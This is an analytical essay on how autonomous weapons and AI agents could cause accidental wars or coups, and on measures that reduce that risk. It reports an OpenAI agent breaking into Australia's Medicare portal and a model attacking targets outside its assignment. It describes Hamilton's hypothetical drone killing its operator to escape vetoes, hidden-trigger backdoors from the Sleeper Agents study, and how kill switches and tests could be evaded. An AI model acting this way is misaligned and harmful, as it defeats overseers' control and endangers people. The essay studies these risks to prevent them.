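So far, governments have responded with condemnation, more air defences and closer monitoring. Dumitrescu (2026) reports in *NATO firmly condemns Russia for violating Romanian, Polish airspace* that, after an earlier missile crashed in Poland, the allies repeated on 12 August that Russia "bears full responsibility" for the violations. This wording is useful in a crisis because it blames Russia without requiring 32 countries to agree on whether the violations were deliberate.

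Pressure to do more is growing. In November, Poland asked its allies to consider shooting down missiles over Ukraine before they reach the border. Gândul's *Varșovia cere interceptarea rachetelor rusești deasupra Ucrainei* (2026) reports that the allies sent a surveillance aircraft but made no decision on the request. Katola's *After Russian missiles crash in Poland, Rubio backs Warsaw's right* (2026) reports that on 2 December the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, backed Poland's right to shoot down missiles over Ukraine. Such a policy might protect Polish villages, but NATO forces would be firing in the airspace of a country at war, where a mistaken shot could hit a crewed aircraft.

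Most of these weapons were probably flying to fixed coordinates, so when they strayed they hit whatever was below, usually a field. A stray drone that could search for targets would be more dangerous. If its software listed fuel tanks as targets and it drifted into Estonia, it could find and hit an Estonian fuel tank, and the strike would look deliberate.

### An intruder in the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an AI agent run by an American company broke into an Australian government website. The agent wasn't a weapon, but Australia had to deal with a foreign intrusion that nobody had ordered.

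OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The agent read program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

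The news travelled slowly:

- *19 June*, Australian time: the agent gets into the portal.
- *By 12 August*: OpenAI finds the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs.
- *10 September*: OpenAI emails an address meant for tip-offs from the public.
- *11 September*: staff at the responsible agency see the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- *15 September*: they confirm the flaw, rate its impact "low" and take the portal offline.
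- *19 September*: the prime minister's office hears about it.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public later that month and called it unacceptable, while his deputy described the impact as "relatively minor". At a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised. He said the company had waited to understand more of the facts, and had learned that it was better to inform people early with partial information. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach by itself, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

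On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review and announced plans for an AI safety regulator, but withheld the full report. Police had not opened a criminal investigation and said nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The review recommended that officials consider deadlines for reporting such incidents. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendations don't yet create a duty to report.

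Australia could stay calm because nobody was hurt and the company, which was from an allied country, confessed. If Australian analysts had found the intruder themselves during a crisis with a rival, and traced it to a company in that rival's country, they would have had much less reason to believe it was an accident. The delays are also worrying. OpenAI took 29 days to pass on what it knew, and the warning took another nine to reach the prime minister's office, while the cabinet in the patrol-boat example had an hour.

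### What held governments back

The most common restraint was that the victim's government didn't want a war or didn't think it could win one. That was enough in 1988, despite 290 deaths and a widespread belief that the attack was deliberate. It was missing in Washington in 1898 and, at least among the leaders who prevailed, in Tokyo in 1937. Autonomy doesn't change whether a government wants war, but it could make leaders more optimistic if they think their machines will win quickly and with few losses. According to Blainey's theory, that optimism is what makes wars likely.

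Low casualties also helped keep these incidents from leading to war. Nobody died when the missile landed in Mian Channu or when Iran shot down the Global Hawk. Autonomy could help prevent escalation when only machines are lost, but a weapon that searches for targets is more likely to kill somebody than a missile that falls in a field.

Autonomy would weaken delay more directly than any other restraint. Trump had time to ask about casualties, and Poland had a night to learn whose missile had hit Przewodów. A battery set to return fire automatically would have fired before anyone could ask either question. The government could still stop there, but it would have to deal with its own attack as well as the first one.

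Doubt worked the same way. Petrov, the Swedish pilot and apparently the Pakistani officers all held back because something didn't fit. Engineers can program a weapon to hold fire when its sensors disagree, and such a weapon might not have shot down Flight 655. But Petrov's best reason for doubt was that five missiles made no sense as a first strike. A weapon can reason that way only if somebody thought to program it to, or if its software can judge an opponent's motives, which would introduce the uncertainties of language models.

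Communication mattered less in these cases than one might expect, since India and OpenAI both communicated badly and no crisis followed. It would matter more after a lethal attack. Autonomy makes early communication harder because the owner may not know what its weapon did, whereas India knew at once that a missile had left its launcher.

### Why surviving a few accidents proves little

These near misses don't show that accidents with weapons almost never cause wars, because a list of near misses leaves out any accident that did cause one. Historians record those accidents among the causes of the war, as they did with the Marco Polo Bridge. Governments also keep some incidents secret, and Petrov's story became widely known only in the 1990s. The historical record is an even weaker guide to the risk of nuclear war, because an accident that caused one might leave no historians alive to record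 it.

Even a fair sample would be too small. Suppose five similar accidents had each had a chance *p* of starting a war. The chance that all five passed peacefully is

(1 − *p*)⁵.

If each accident had a 45% chance of starting a war, all five would still end peacefully about one time in 20. Five accidents without a war therefore rule out only chances above 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the chance is below 1% would take about 300 accidents without a war.

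Hellman, an engineer who studies nuclear risk, thinks a short record can hold more information than this. He compares each year without nuclear war to a coin toss that came up tails, and suggests looking at how the coin landed. If it fell flat every time, it is probably weighted towards tails, but if it sometimes teetered on its edge, the danger is greater than the number of tails suggests. He considers 1962 a clear case of teetering, since President Kennedy later put the odds of war between one in three and even.

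This is a good reason to study near misses, but somebody has to judge how close each one came to war. In Petrov's case, that depends on what his superiors would have done with a different report, and nobody knows. Bennett adds that such studies have made flying and anaesthesia safer because those fields, unlike war, have many incidents to learn from and few people trying to cause a disaster.

The NATO incursions are the largest recent sample. Lemieux counts 58 since 2022, none of which led to a war between Russia and NATO. If the incidents were all alike and independent, this record would rule out a chance of war above about 5% per incident. But at 25 incidents a year, a 5% chance each time would mean a 72% chance of war every year. Both sides have seemed keen to avoid fighting each other, so the real risk is surely far lower, but the count alone can't establish that.

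## Could autonomous weapons turn against the state they were built to defend?

Asaro's 2008 chapter also imagines machines taking over a whole nation. A magazine article quoted by the Lifeboat Foundation describes this as "a sort of revolution or civil war" and reports that Asaro asked whether a third country would then have just cause to intervene. Asaro doesn't seem to have considered this the most pressing danger. In the interview *Military Robots and Just War Theory* (2010), Asaro said that decisions in a robot war might end tens or hundreds of lives at a time, and mentioned robots taking over only in brackets.

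His scenario could come about in three ways. A foreign enemy might seize the weapons, insiders might use them for a coup, or the weapons might pursue aims of their own. All three could look the same at first, with the country's own drones over the capital and a ministry on fire. But each would require very different conditions to succeed and give other countries different reasons to get involved.

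### Would another country have just cause to intervene?

Walzer starts from a rule against intervention. A people has the right to settle its own political future, by fighting if necessary, and foreign troops would take that decision away. He allows a few exceptions, such as a war to stop a massacre. The table applies his theory, along with the law of self-defence, to the takeover.

| Who directs the weapons | What has happened | Another country's case for intervening |
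|---|---|---|
| A foreign enemy | An attack with stolen weapons | Strong, if the victim asks for help in defending itself |
| The state's own officers or officials | A coup | Weak, unless the plotters start a massacre |
| No human | A rebellion by machines, or a fault that resembles one | Strong, if a surviving government asks for help or the machines are killing people on a large scale |

The third row is the case Asaro seems to have had in mind, and Walzer's rule fits it badly. The rule protects a people's right to govern itself, and machines are not part of the people. A foreign air force that destroyed the machines would not take that right away from the citizens, provided it then left.

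The foreign government may find it difficult to tell which row applies. If it mistakes a coup for a machine rebellion, it joins a civil war. It could also pretend to make this mistake, since "their weapons are out of control" would be a convenient excuse for an invasion. Even a sincere rescue could start a war by accident, because the government under attack might see foreign aircraft cross the border on the same day its own drones turned on it and conclude that the neighbour had arranged both.

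### A stolen arsenal

An enemy could seize autonomous weapons by the same routes as a hacker who wants to provoke a war between two other states. Lin and colleagues noted in 2008 that autonomy makes the theft worse in one respect, because it removes the human operator, whom they call the "soft underbelly" of older systems. Defenders can stop a captured tank by stopping its crew, but a reprogrammed autonomous weapon has no crew.

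The obvious remedy is a *kill switch*, a command that shuts the weapon off, but Lin and colleagues warn that enemies may target the switch. An enemy who found it could turn off a country's drones an hour before invading. This would be simpler than retargeting the drones and almost as useful to the enemy.

Taking over a country with its own weapons would be much harder than damaging it. The enemy would have to keep control of them for weeks while the owner's technicians cut off the power, blocked the radio links and stopped loading ammunition. A single night of attacks is much more plausible, but even that could start a war, because the owner would recognise its own drones without knowing who had steered them, and might blame the wrong country or its own generals.

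### Soldiers who refuse

Ordinary armies have carried out many coups without any technical breakthrough. The concern is that autonomous weapons would make coups easier by removing people who might refuse to take part.

On 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers moved slowly and avoided using force. Lawmakers got inside and voted 190 to 0 to end martial law, which was over within about six hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it credited the quick end partly to how passively soldiers and police had carried out their orders.

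Soldiers can also stop their own commanders. In April 1961, four retired French generals seized Algiers to prevent Algeria's independence. President de Gaulle broadcast an appeal for soldiers to disobey the generals. Conscripts heard it on their transistor radios, and many refused to cooperate with the revolt. It collapsed within days.

This check often fails. In May 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army replaced him, and other officers led in the troops, who killed hundreds of people at the very least. Still, a government that has to replace generals loses time and learns that it cannot count on everyone. Asaro also mentions nuclear training exercises in which many people who didn't know it was a simulation did not "push the button" when ordered to.

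In its 2012 *case against killer robots*, Human Rights Watch argues that robots without emotions could serve dictators who would otherwise fear that their troops might turn on them. It says emotions don't always lead to irrational killing, because people are more reluctant to hurt someone they identify with. This reluctance matters most when soldiers face their own neighbours. Human Rights Watch is responding to supporters of autonomous weapons, who often present the absence of fear and anger as an advantage.

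Replacing soldiers also removes two less obvious obstacles to a coup. One is that refusal spreads. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that a coup is largely a coordination problem, in which officers try to join the side they expect to win. If one regiment publicly refuses, others may decide that the coup is failing and refuse too. A drone programmed to accept orders from a certain account will keep accepting them whichever side is winning.

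The other obstacle is secrecy. Each extra plotter is another chance for the plan to leak, just as each extra judgement is another chance for a border drone to fire by mistake. If each person had a 2% chance of leaking the plan, a made-up figure, a plot that needed 200 people would leak about 98% of the time. If automation cut the number to five, that would fall to about 10%. Real plotters choose people they trust, and their risks aren't independent, but needing fewer people still helps them keep the plan secret.

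### Arendt on robot armies

The philosopher Hannah Arendt worried about robot armies before anyone could build one. In *On Violence* (1970), she distinguished power, which comes from people acting together, from violence, which depends on tools. Even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers, so he depends on some people's support. She thought robot soldiers could end that dependence, and one man might then destroy anyone he pleased at the push of a button.

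Asaro takes up her argument in his interview. He says robot armies could let smaller groups dominate larger territories and populations, or commit genocide faster and with fewer human collaborators. He reports that Arendt considered them potentially more insidious than atomic weapons for this reason. The comparison makes sense for a coup, because drones that can recognise faces and patrol streets would be well suited to arresting a parliament, a task for which nuclear weapons are useless.

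But Asaro also says that even the most ruthless and technologically advanced tyranny could not last unless it brought the people's interests sufficiently into line with its own. This seems to contradict Arendt's fear, but both can be right if we separate seizing a country from running it. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and the elected German government fled. Civil servants refused to work for the new rulers, a general strike shut down the city, and the coup collapsed after four days. Armed robots would not have kept the trams running or paid the state's bills, but they could have shot strikers, which human soldiers might have refused to do.

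Another objection to the argument is that soldiers usually carry out coups, and a machine has no ambition, no grievance about pay and no attachment to a popular general. An elected president might be safer with a force of machines that obeyed only a lawful government than with a human army.

That is a serious reply, but it depends on who can give the machines orders and change their software. Whoever holds a few passwords could control an automated army without the cooperation of the thousands of people a human army needs. A country with a history of mutinies might gain from replacing soldiers with machines while its government stayed lawful, but lose badly if a president decided to stay in office after losing an election.

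### Secretly loyal systems

The fullest treatment of this danger is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought. They describe three things that could help a small group seize power with advanced AI:

- *Singular loyalty*: AI systems openly obey one person, such as a head of state, and replace soldiers and officials who might have refused.
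- *Secret loyalty*: AI systems appear to serve an institution but follow somebody else's orders when it matters.
- *Exclusive access*: a few people control much better AI than anyone else has, and use it to plan, persuade and hack.

Secret loyalty is the most unusual of these because a person can exploit it without holding high office. Suppose an executive at a company that supplies drone software adds a hidden instruction that makes a drone accept orders from a second account when it receives a certain code. The army tests the drones for years and they work perfectly. Then one night the executive sends the code and orders the drones to surround the defence ministry.

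This resembles the hidden code in the example where state C provokes a war between A and B, except that the person who plants it wants to control the drones' owner. The weapon itself doesn't need clever AI. Davidson and colleagues also worry about a more advanced version, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. A secretly loyal system could then pass on its loyalty, so one act of sabotage might affect weapons not yet designed.

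Ordinary testing would probably miss a hidden code. If it is 32 bits long, there are about 4.3 billion possibilities, so a million random guesses would have about a 1 in 4,300 chance of finding it. Inspectors who read the software line by line would have a much better chance, but they can't read a large neural network in the same way. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, trained language models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

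Anthropic's researchers then found that a simple test of such models' internal activity could detect with high accuracy when they were about to misbehave. This suggests that inspectors may not need to guess the code. But the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves, and an insider who knew about the test might find a way to evade it.

A coup may not require many autonomous weapons. Davidson and colleagues point out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene. A small automated force near the capital could therefore be more dangerous than a large one on a distant border. Automation has reduced the number of people whose cooperation plotters would need, but people still launch, charge and rearm nearly all military drones, so plotters would have to recruit or deceive some of them.

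Lin and colleagues considered a narrower case, in which a rogue officer takes control of military robots, and compared it to a rogue officer taking control of nuclear weapons. They found the risk from robots too similar to justify delaying their development. The comparison is reasonable for an attack on a foreign country. It fails for a coup, because an officer with one nuclear bomb could carry out a threat against his own capital only by destroying it.

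One possible safeguard is to build weapons that refuse some orders. Engadget's *Philosopher ponders the implications of robot warfare* (2009) mentions that Asaro discussed the benefits of such weapons in an interview that year. The roboticist Ron Arkin had proposed an "ethical governor", software that blocks attacks that would break the laws of war. A similar program could keep armed drones from flying over the country's own parliament.

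Few of the useful rules would be as easy to write as that one. If a president orders drones to guard parliament against rioters, he could be defending the constitution or starting a coup, depending on what he intends and what the courts have said. Asaro doubts that robots could interpret legal rules in new situations, and observes that designers can only give them interpretations that people made earlier. Whoever writes the list of forbidden orders would also gain some power over the government.

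Lin and colleagues describe a case in which a commander orders a robot to attack a house full of insurgents, but the robot's sensors detect children through the walls and it refuses. They ask whether the army should defer to the robot, which may have better information, or to the officer. Giving weapons wide discretion to refuse orders makes them less useful to plotters, but it also makes it harder to tell whether a refusal is a safeguard working or the first sign that a machine no longer obeys anybody.

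### What a rebellion would require

A weapon can attack its own side without rebelling. The Patriot batteries that shot down allied aircraft in 2003 were still serving their owners' purpose, but with false information. A rebellion requires a system that can plan, has a goal that conflicts with its owner's, and controls enough force to achieve that goal.

To turn against its own state, an autonomous weapon would need general planning ability. It would have to work out who could stop it and how, and probably hide its intentions until it was ready. A drone that can only tell a truck from a bus cannot plot against a government, because it has no representation of one.

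An autonomous weapon could come into conflict with its owner without hatred or consciousness. In a 2009 interview quoted by the blog Cathode Tan (2009), Asaro said that robots were a long way from being moral agents in Kant's sense, who work out for themselves what they ought to do. But even a machine with no values of its own may act against its owner if somebody specifies its goal badly.

The best-known illustration is a hypothetical simulation that was first described as real. In May 2023, US Air Force Colonel Tucker Hamilton told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. The drone killed its operator because he sometimes vetoed an attack. When the designers penalised it for killing him, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders. Hamilton later said he had misspoken and was describing a thought experiment,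 and the Air Force denied running any such simulation.

The reasoning behind the story is sound, however. Suppose the drone finds ten sites worth 10 points each and expects vetoes on three of them. Obeying earns 70 points, while silencing the operator earns 100. A penalty of 20 for killing him still leaves 80, so it would not be enough. If *N* is the number of sites, *s* the points for each and *v* the share the operator vetoes, the penalty has to be greater than

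*v* × *N* × *s*,

which is 30 here. Even a large penalty leaves the tower unprotected unless the designers thought of it. They could instead give full points for obeying a veto, but then the drone could score just as well by proposing targets that it knows the operator will reject.

A drone now in service would not do this. Its makers train its software to recognise targets before they sell it, and in flight the software doesn't compare plans by how many points they would earn. The story applies to a system that searches for ways to reach a goal and knows enough about the world to work out that its operator is in the way.

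Even with a conflicting goal and the ability to plan, an autonomous system could achieve little unless its weapons kept working. A drone with four missiles and a day's fuel can do terrible damage, but then somebody has to rearm it. To hold a country, a rebellious system would need factories, power stations and repair crews, or people willing to run them. Lin and colleagues thought in 2008 that robots would not be able to manufacture other robots entirely by themselves, or radically evolve their own intelligence, for "quite some time". AI has since advanced a great deal, but armies still depend on people for supplies and repairs. A system might get this help by deceiving or paying people, but it would still depend on their cooperation.

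### Dombrovszki's reply

In *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Dombrovszki (2021) cites Asaro's chapter and calls the fear of rebellion ill-founded. He distinguishes *general* AI, which could in principle solve any problem, from *modular* AI, which does one task. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, could only play chess. He grants that a weapon with general AI would justify the fear, but as far as anyone knows, armies are not trying to build one. They want machines that carry out orders without emotions or irrelevant considerations, so general intelligence would be a drawback.

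This is a good reply about the weapon itself. A $150 guidance module that keeps a drone pointed at a vehicle won't turn against the state. Neither will the Molniyas over Zaporizhzhia, even if the Ukrainian account of them is entirely correct. Software that searches a street for fuel tanks can kill the wrong people, but it can't adopt a different goal.

But Dombrovszki wrote before language models became widely useful, and his claim about what armies want now looks less convincing. By July 2025 the Pentagon had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, whose main products are general-purpose models. These models are attractive because a single one can summarise intelligence, write code and draft plans. An army that wants help with all of these will also get many abilities it never asked for, because the companies train their models on a huge range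 of material.

Militaries mostly use these models in offices and command software rather than in weapons, so it is misleading to ask whether a drone's AI is narrow. If a general-purpose model assigns tasks to 500 drones, the system as a whole can plan even if each drone is as simple as Dombrovszki expects. An army would then have general AI in charge of weapons without having decided to put general AI in the weapons themselves.

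A weaker version of his reply still holds. Being able to plan doesn't give a system a goal that conflicts with its owner's, and a model that only drafts orders for an officer controls no force directly. Armies could keep things that way, but they would be relying on how they had set up the system and how well they had trained the model, and no longer on the machine being too simple to rebel.

Dombrovszki also treats malfunction, hacking and theft as one problem, because he thinks their consequences are similar. He argues that a failure would hurt only combatants, because autonomous weapons would operate only in militarised zones and carry no weapons of mass destruction. But the three civilians killed in Zaporizhzhia were 14 kilometres from the front. His assumption is even weaker when the weapons turn on their owner, because armies keep bases and weapons depots near their own cities. Hacking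 and theft also differ from malfunction because a plotter can keep correcting his plan when something goes wrong.

### Agents that exceed their instructions

General-purpose AI agents have already gone beyond their instructions. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into Australia's Medicare portal. In a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber filters switched off, attacked targets outside its assignment in nearly three in ten runs.

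Both attacks involved several steps that nobody had requested, so these systems have some of the planning ability that a rebellion requires. The other two requirements were largely missing. The Medicare agent went beyond what it was allowed to do, but it was apparently still looking for data when it broke in, not pursuing a lasting goal of its own, such as replacing OpenAI's managers. Neither system controlled any weapons, and the Institute's targets were simulated.

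Large groups of agents could also lack a restraint found among soldiers, who may hesitate when others refuse to take part. If two-fifths of a battalion stayed in barracks, it would probably struggle to seize a capital, because the rest would wonder whether to go on. But if 400 of the 1,000 agents helping to run an army's drones didn't join an unauthorised attack, the other 600 might carry on regardless, unless somebody had built them to stop when others refuse.

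The difference between overstepping and rebelling may not reassure everyone. An agent that breaks into a website to finish its research has shown that it may treat rules as obstacles, as the drone in Hamilton's story did. If armies give such systems more ambitious goals and more equipment, the conflict could become more serious even if nobody programs them to want power. However, an agent may behave differently under a commander's live orders than on a research task or in a simulation.

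A military system that exceeded its instructions would be dangerous well before its behaviour amounted to rebellion. A weapon's scope includes where it may fly, what it may attack and when it has to stop. Suppose a command model sends drones 1,000 orders a day and stays within its scope 99.9% of the time. It would issue an average of one unauthorised order a day. Few of those orders would send a drone against its own government, since nothing in the task would normally call for that, but on a border patrol many more might send one across the border.

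## What would make such a war less likely?

The formula for accidental wars multiplies four factors, so halving any one of them halves the expected number of wars. Engineers have most influence over *n*, the number of unordered attacks. The other three depend more on governments: whether the victim blames the owner (*a*), whether it hits back (*r*) and whether the fighting continues after the mistake becomes known (*c*). Some measures are harder to judge because they lower one factor while raising another.

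### Less time and less room to go wrong

A military can reduce attacks that nobody ordered by limiting where a weapon may fire, how long it stays armed and what it may attack. Suppose a drone's mistakes are proportional to the number of boats it assesses, and boats are spread evenly across its area and through the night. Arming it for two hours instead of eight, over a quarter of the area, would cut its mistakes to a sixteenth. If its target list contains only missiles in flight, it will fire on a boat only if it misidentifies the boat as a missile. An area limit works only if the drone's position reading is correct, so the drone needs a second way of checking its position in case somebody fakes its navigation signal.

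Rules requiring weapons to disable themselves are more than a century old. A Hague convention of 1907 banned drifting naval mines unless they became harmless within an hour after the side that laid them lost control of them. Rules from 1996 require at least 90% of anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days, and allow no more than one in 1,000 to still work after 120 days. A mine cannot be recalled once it is laid, and states agreed on these limits without first defining autonomy. But a timer doesn't limit what a weapon does before time runs out, so a drone with four missiles could fire them all in its first minute. Commanders also dislike short timers because an enemy can wait for them to expire.

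The US Defense Department set similar limits in Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. An autonomous weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request an operator's input before continuing. Its makers must test it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, protect it from tampering, and give operators a clear way to switch it off. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons twice, before development and before fielding.

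The exceptions matter for accidental war. Weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden attacks, with an operator supervising, don't need the senior review. The 2023 revision also exempted supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels by firing at equipment. If two rival navies put such weapons on their uncrewed boats, the situation would be fairly close to the border example, except that an operator would be watching on each side. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when the military need is urgent.

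The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. The department can change the directive, and a December 2023 law requires it only to notify Congress when it does. The rules probably make American weapons safer, but a rival that can't see the reviews or the waivers has little reason to rely on those rules.

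*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article about AI and nuclear risk, gives a more hopeful view of what armies will do without outside pressure. It argues that militaries want their systems to work and that leaders don't like to limit their own options in a crisis. The American military has also been slower to adopt AI because it is hard to validate. The argument is persuasive for nuclear early warning, where an error could destroy the country that made it, and where engineers would have to train the software on simulated attacks because they have so few real ones. It is less persuasive for a cheap drone in a country at war. An army may also deploy a system it knows is flawed. The US Army took Patriot to Iraq even though its own tests had shown that the system misclassified aircraft.

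According to the same article, trust in a technology is likely to change as the technology ages. In early "hype periods" people trust it more than it deserves, and later they may trust it too little. If that is right, the riskiest time is just after an army fields a new weapon. A sensible army would start with the tightest limits and loosen them as evidence comes in.

### Whether to keep the radio link

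A radio link lets commanders recall a weapon that is making a mistake, but it also makes the weapon much easier to hack. Designers have options other than accepting that risk or giving up the ability to recall the weapon.

| Design | Can the owner stop the weapon? | What an enemy could do by radio |
|---|---|---|
| Full link that carries any order | Yes, unless somebody jams it | Choose new targets, if he breaks in |
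| Link that accepts only an order to stop | Yes, unless somebody jams it | Stop the weapon, if he can forge the order |
| Weapon that needs fresh permission every ten minutes | Yes, by staying silent | Stop it by jamming, or keep it armed by forging permission |
| No link, with a timer | Not before the timer runs out | Only deceive its sensors |

For a full link, the question is whether recall prevents more attacks than intruders cause. Let *f* be the number of serious faults a year and *k* the attacks that recall prevents in each. Let *h* be the number of successful intrusions a year and *j* the attacks that result from each. The link reduces unordered attacks only if

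*f* × *k* > *h* × *j*.

Suppose the fleet has one serious fault every ten years, and the recall link stops three of the four attacks that would follow. The link then prevents 0.3 attacks a year. If an intruder breaks in through it once every 50 years and causes ten attacks, it also adds 0.2 a year. On these made-up numbers, the link is worth having unless intruders succeed more often than about once every 33 years. But this comparison favors the link because it counts all attacks equally, and an intruder can choose a night when the two governments are already close to fighting and an attack is more likely to start a war.

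A link that accepts only an order to stop looks much better, because an intruder who breaks into it can't make the weapon attack anybody. It keeps most of the benefit of recall for preventing accidental war, with little of the danger. The military drawback is that, like any kill switch, it gives an enemy a way to disarm the whole fleet. If the weapons need fresh permission to continue, the enemy doesn't even have to steal a code, because a strong jammer is enough. This is why armies at the front in Ukraine want weapons that work with no link at all.

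If jamming disarms a border drone in peacetime, its owner loses only a night's patrol. The owner could therefore use weapons that stop when they lose contact and, once a war has begun, switch to weapons that keep operating without it. A surprise attack may itself begin with jamming, which is a real weakness of this approach, but sudden jamming along a whole border would also warn the crewed forces behind it.

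It is easier to record what a drone does than to keep control of it. A drone could transmit one short message as it fires, giving its position, a picture and what it took the target to be. The explosion is about to reveal the drone's position anyway, and an intruder can't send orders through a radio that only transmits. The owner would then have a record to show the neighbour even if the drone sank with the boat. Jamming could block the message, and a spoofed drone would report the wrong position, but a picture of the patrol boat might still help to explain the mistake. Such a record would lower *a* and *c* but not *n*.

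### Asaro's argument against automatic replies

An army can lower *r* by not letting its weapons retaliate on their own. The usual argument for letting them is that people react too slowly. In his 2010 interview, Asaro recalls that supporters of the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence plan nicknamed "Star Wars", argued in the 1980s that nobody could react in time to a nuclear assault, so both the defence and the retaliation should be fully automatic.

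He thinks this intuition misleads people. If the attack is very unlikely and the automated system can malfunction in many ways, a catastrophe caused by a malfunction may be more likely than the one the system is meant to prevent.

To see when he is right, let *p* be the yearly chance of the attack, and *s* the amount by which automation lowers the chance that such an attack ends in catastrophe. Let *m* be the extra yearly chance that automation causes an equally bad catastrophe by itself. Automation reduces the total risk only if

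*p* × *s* > *m*.

Suppose the attack has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, and automation would cut the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 30%, so *s* is 0.5. Suppose also that the automated system has a one-in-500 chance each year of starting a war by mistake. Automation then removes an annual risk of 0.0005 and adds one of 0.002, four times as much. It would reduce the overall risk if the annual chance of attack rose above 0.004 (one in 250), or if the malfunction rate fell below 0.0005 (one in 2,000). These values are illustrative, and nobody could measure the real ones with any confidence. Asaro says there is no easy way to measure such risks.

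Supporters of automation might reply that the two catastrophes aren't equally bad. If losing to a surprise attack were ten times worse than a war started by mistake, the left side would grow to 0.005 and the comparison would favor automation. Asaro warns against this kind of reasoning when people apply it to the fate of the whole world, because stakes that large can seem to justify anything, however improbable the danger. In the nuclear case, the stakes also belong on both sides of the comparison, because an automatic retaliation launched by mistake could start the same nuclear war it was meant to deter.

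The argument supports a rule about when a commander may switch the automatic mode on. For a warship in the Red Sea in 2024, *p* was close to one, and an automatic gun could be worth its risks, but *p* is tiny for the same gun guarding a quiet border. Asaro concludes that states should seek an international ban on all autonomous lethal systems and require significant human involvement in the use of lethal force, but the inequality doesn't support a ban that broad.

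Such a rule is hardest to apply in a crisis. Suppose tension raises *p* tenfold, to one in 100. The automated system now removes a risk of 0.005 and adds 0.002, so the commander turns it on. But a stray shot is also more likely to start a war when both sides expect war. If tension raises *m* tenfold as well, the system adds a risk of 0.02, which is again four times the risk it removes. A commander watching the enemy's ships will notice the rise in *p* more easily than the rise in *m*.

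### A person with seconds to decide

Putting a person back in the loop lowers *m* only if that person catches the machine's mistakes, and a person with only seconds to decide has very little control. The Patriot crew had a minute to decide and still shot down the Tornado.

Asaro proposes giving the person better information. He says software should filter it and show how and when each item was obtained and how far to trust it. The Patriot crew's screen, for example, might have shown that the battery had no codes for the simpler identification system, so the aircraft's lack of reply was weaker evidence than it seemed. Asaro also favors using Arkin's ethical governor, the software that blocks unlawful attacks, to warn a human who is about to make a mistake. The human would have to override the warning before firing, so a wrongful attack would require errors by both the person and the machine.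 But people can learn to ignore warnings, as did the crew in the American cybersecurity tests whose warning light was always red.

Keeping armed drones farther apart may help more than a better screen. A missile that covers five kilometres in 17 seconds would need almost three minutes to cover 50, and most small missiles couldn't fly that far. If two states each kept their armed drones 25 kilometres back from a disputed line, officers on both sides would have time to make a telephone call. But neither state could easily defend the strip in between, and the one that cares more about the territory would be tempted to move forward.

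A government can also wait before responding if it knows that its forces will survive the first blow. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* mainly predicts that, with nuclear weapons, the more confident a state is that it could still retaliate after an attack, the less likely it is to use AI in ways that speed up escalation. The same should be true of drones. If an army scatters its launchers instead of parking them all beside one road, it can lose a few and still fight back, so it has less reason to fire before it finds out what happened. But AI may also reduce this confidence, since better surveillance could help a rival track mobile launchers and submarines.

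Armies could also stop their machines from attacking anything with people in it unless a human approves. In the border example, two drones had gone down before West's software fired at the trucks. Under this rule, a West officer would have had to approve that shot, and he might have waited to see what the twelve drones did. Lin-Greenberg's players were relaxed about losing a Predator, which suggests that governments can tolerate an exchange that destroys only machines. An enemy could exploit the rule by putting one soldier in every launcher, but a human could still approve the shot, and the defender would lose only the time that decision takes.

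### What rivals have promised each other

During the Cold War, rivals who both wanted to avoid accidental war developed confidence-building measures, arrangements that make misreading each other less likely. The most commonly cited model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 after years of collisions and near-collisions between their ships and aircraft. The two navies promised to keep clear of each other's formations and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at each other's ships. They also met every year to review complaints.

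*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement on the same pattern. It would give states a forum to share information about where they deploy military systems that use machine learning, and it could build on the talks that China and the United States already hold about incidents at sea. Such a forum might lower *a*, because a government that already knows what kind of drone patrols its border, and how that kind has failed before, has more reason to believe that an incident was a malfunction.

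The comparison with 1972 is flawed because a captain can see a gun pointing at him but not whether a drone has permission to return fire. An agreement would work better if it covered behaviour that radar can detect. For example, East and West could have agreed, without revealing their software, never to bring more than eight armed drones within five kilometres of their border. East's programmers would then have had to respect that limit, and West's secret threshold of ten would never have mattered.

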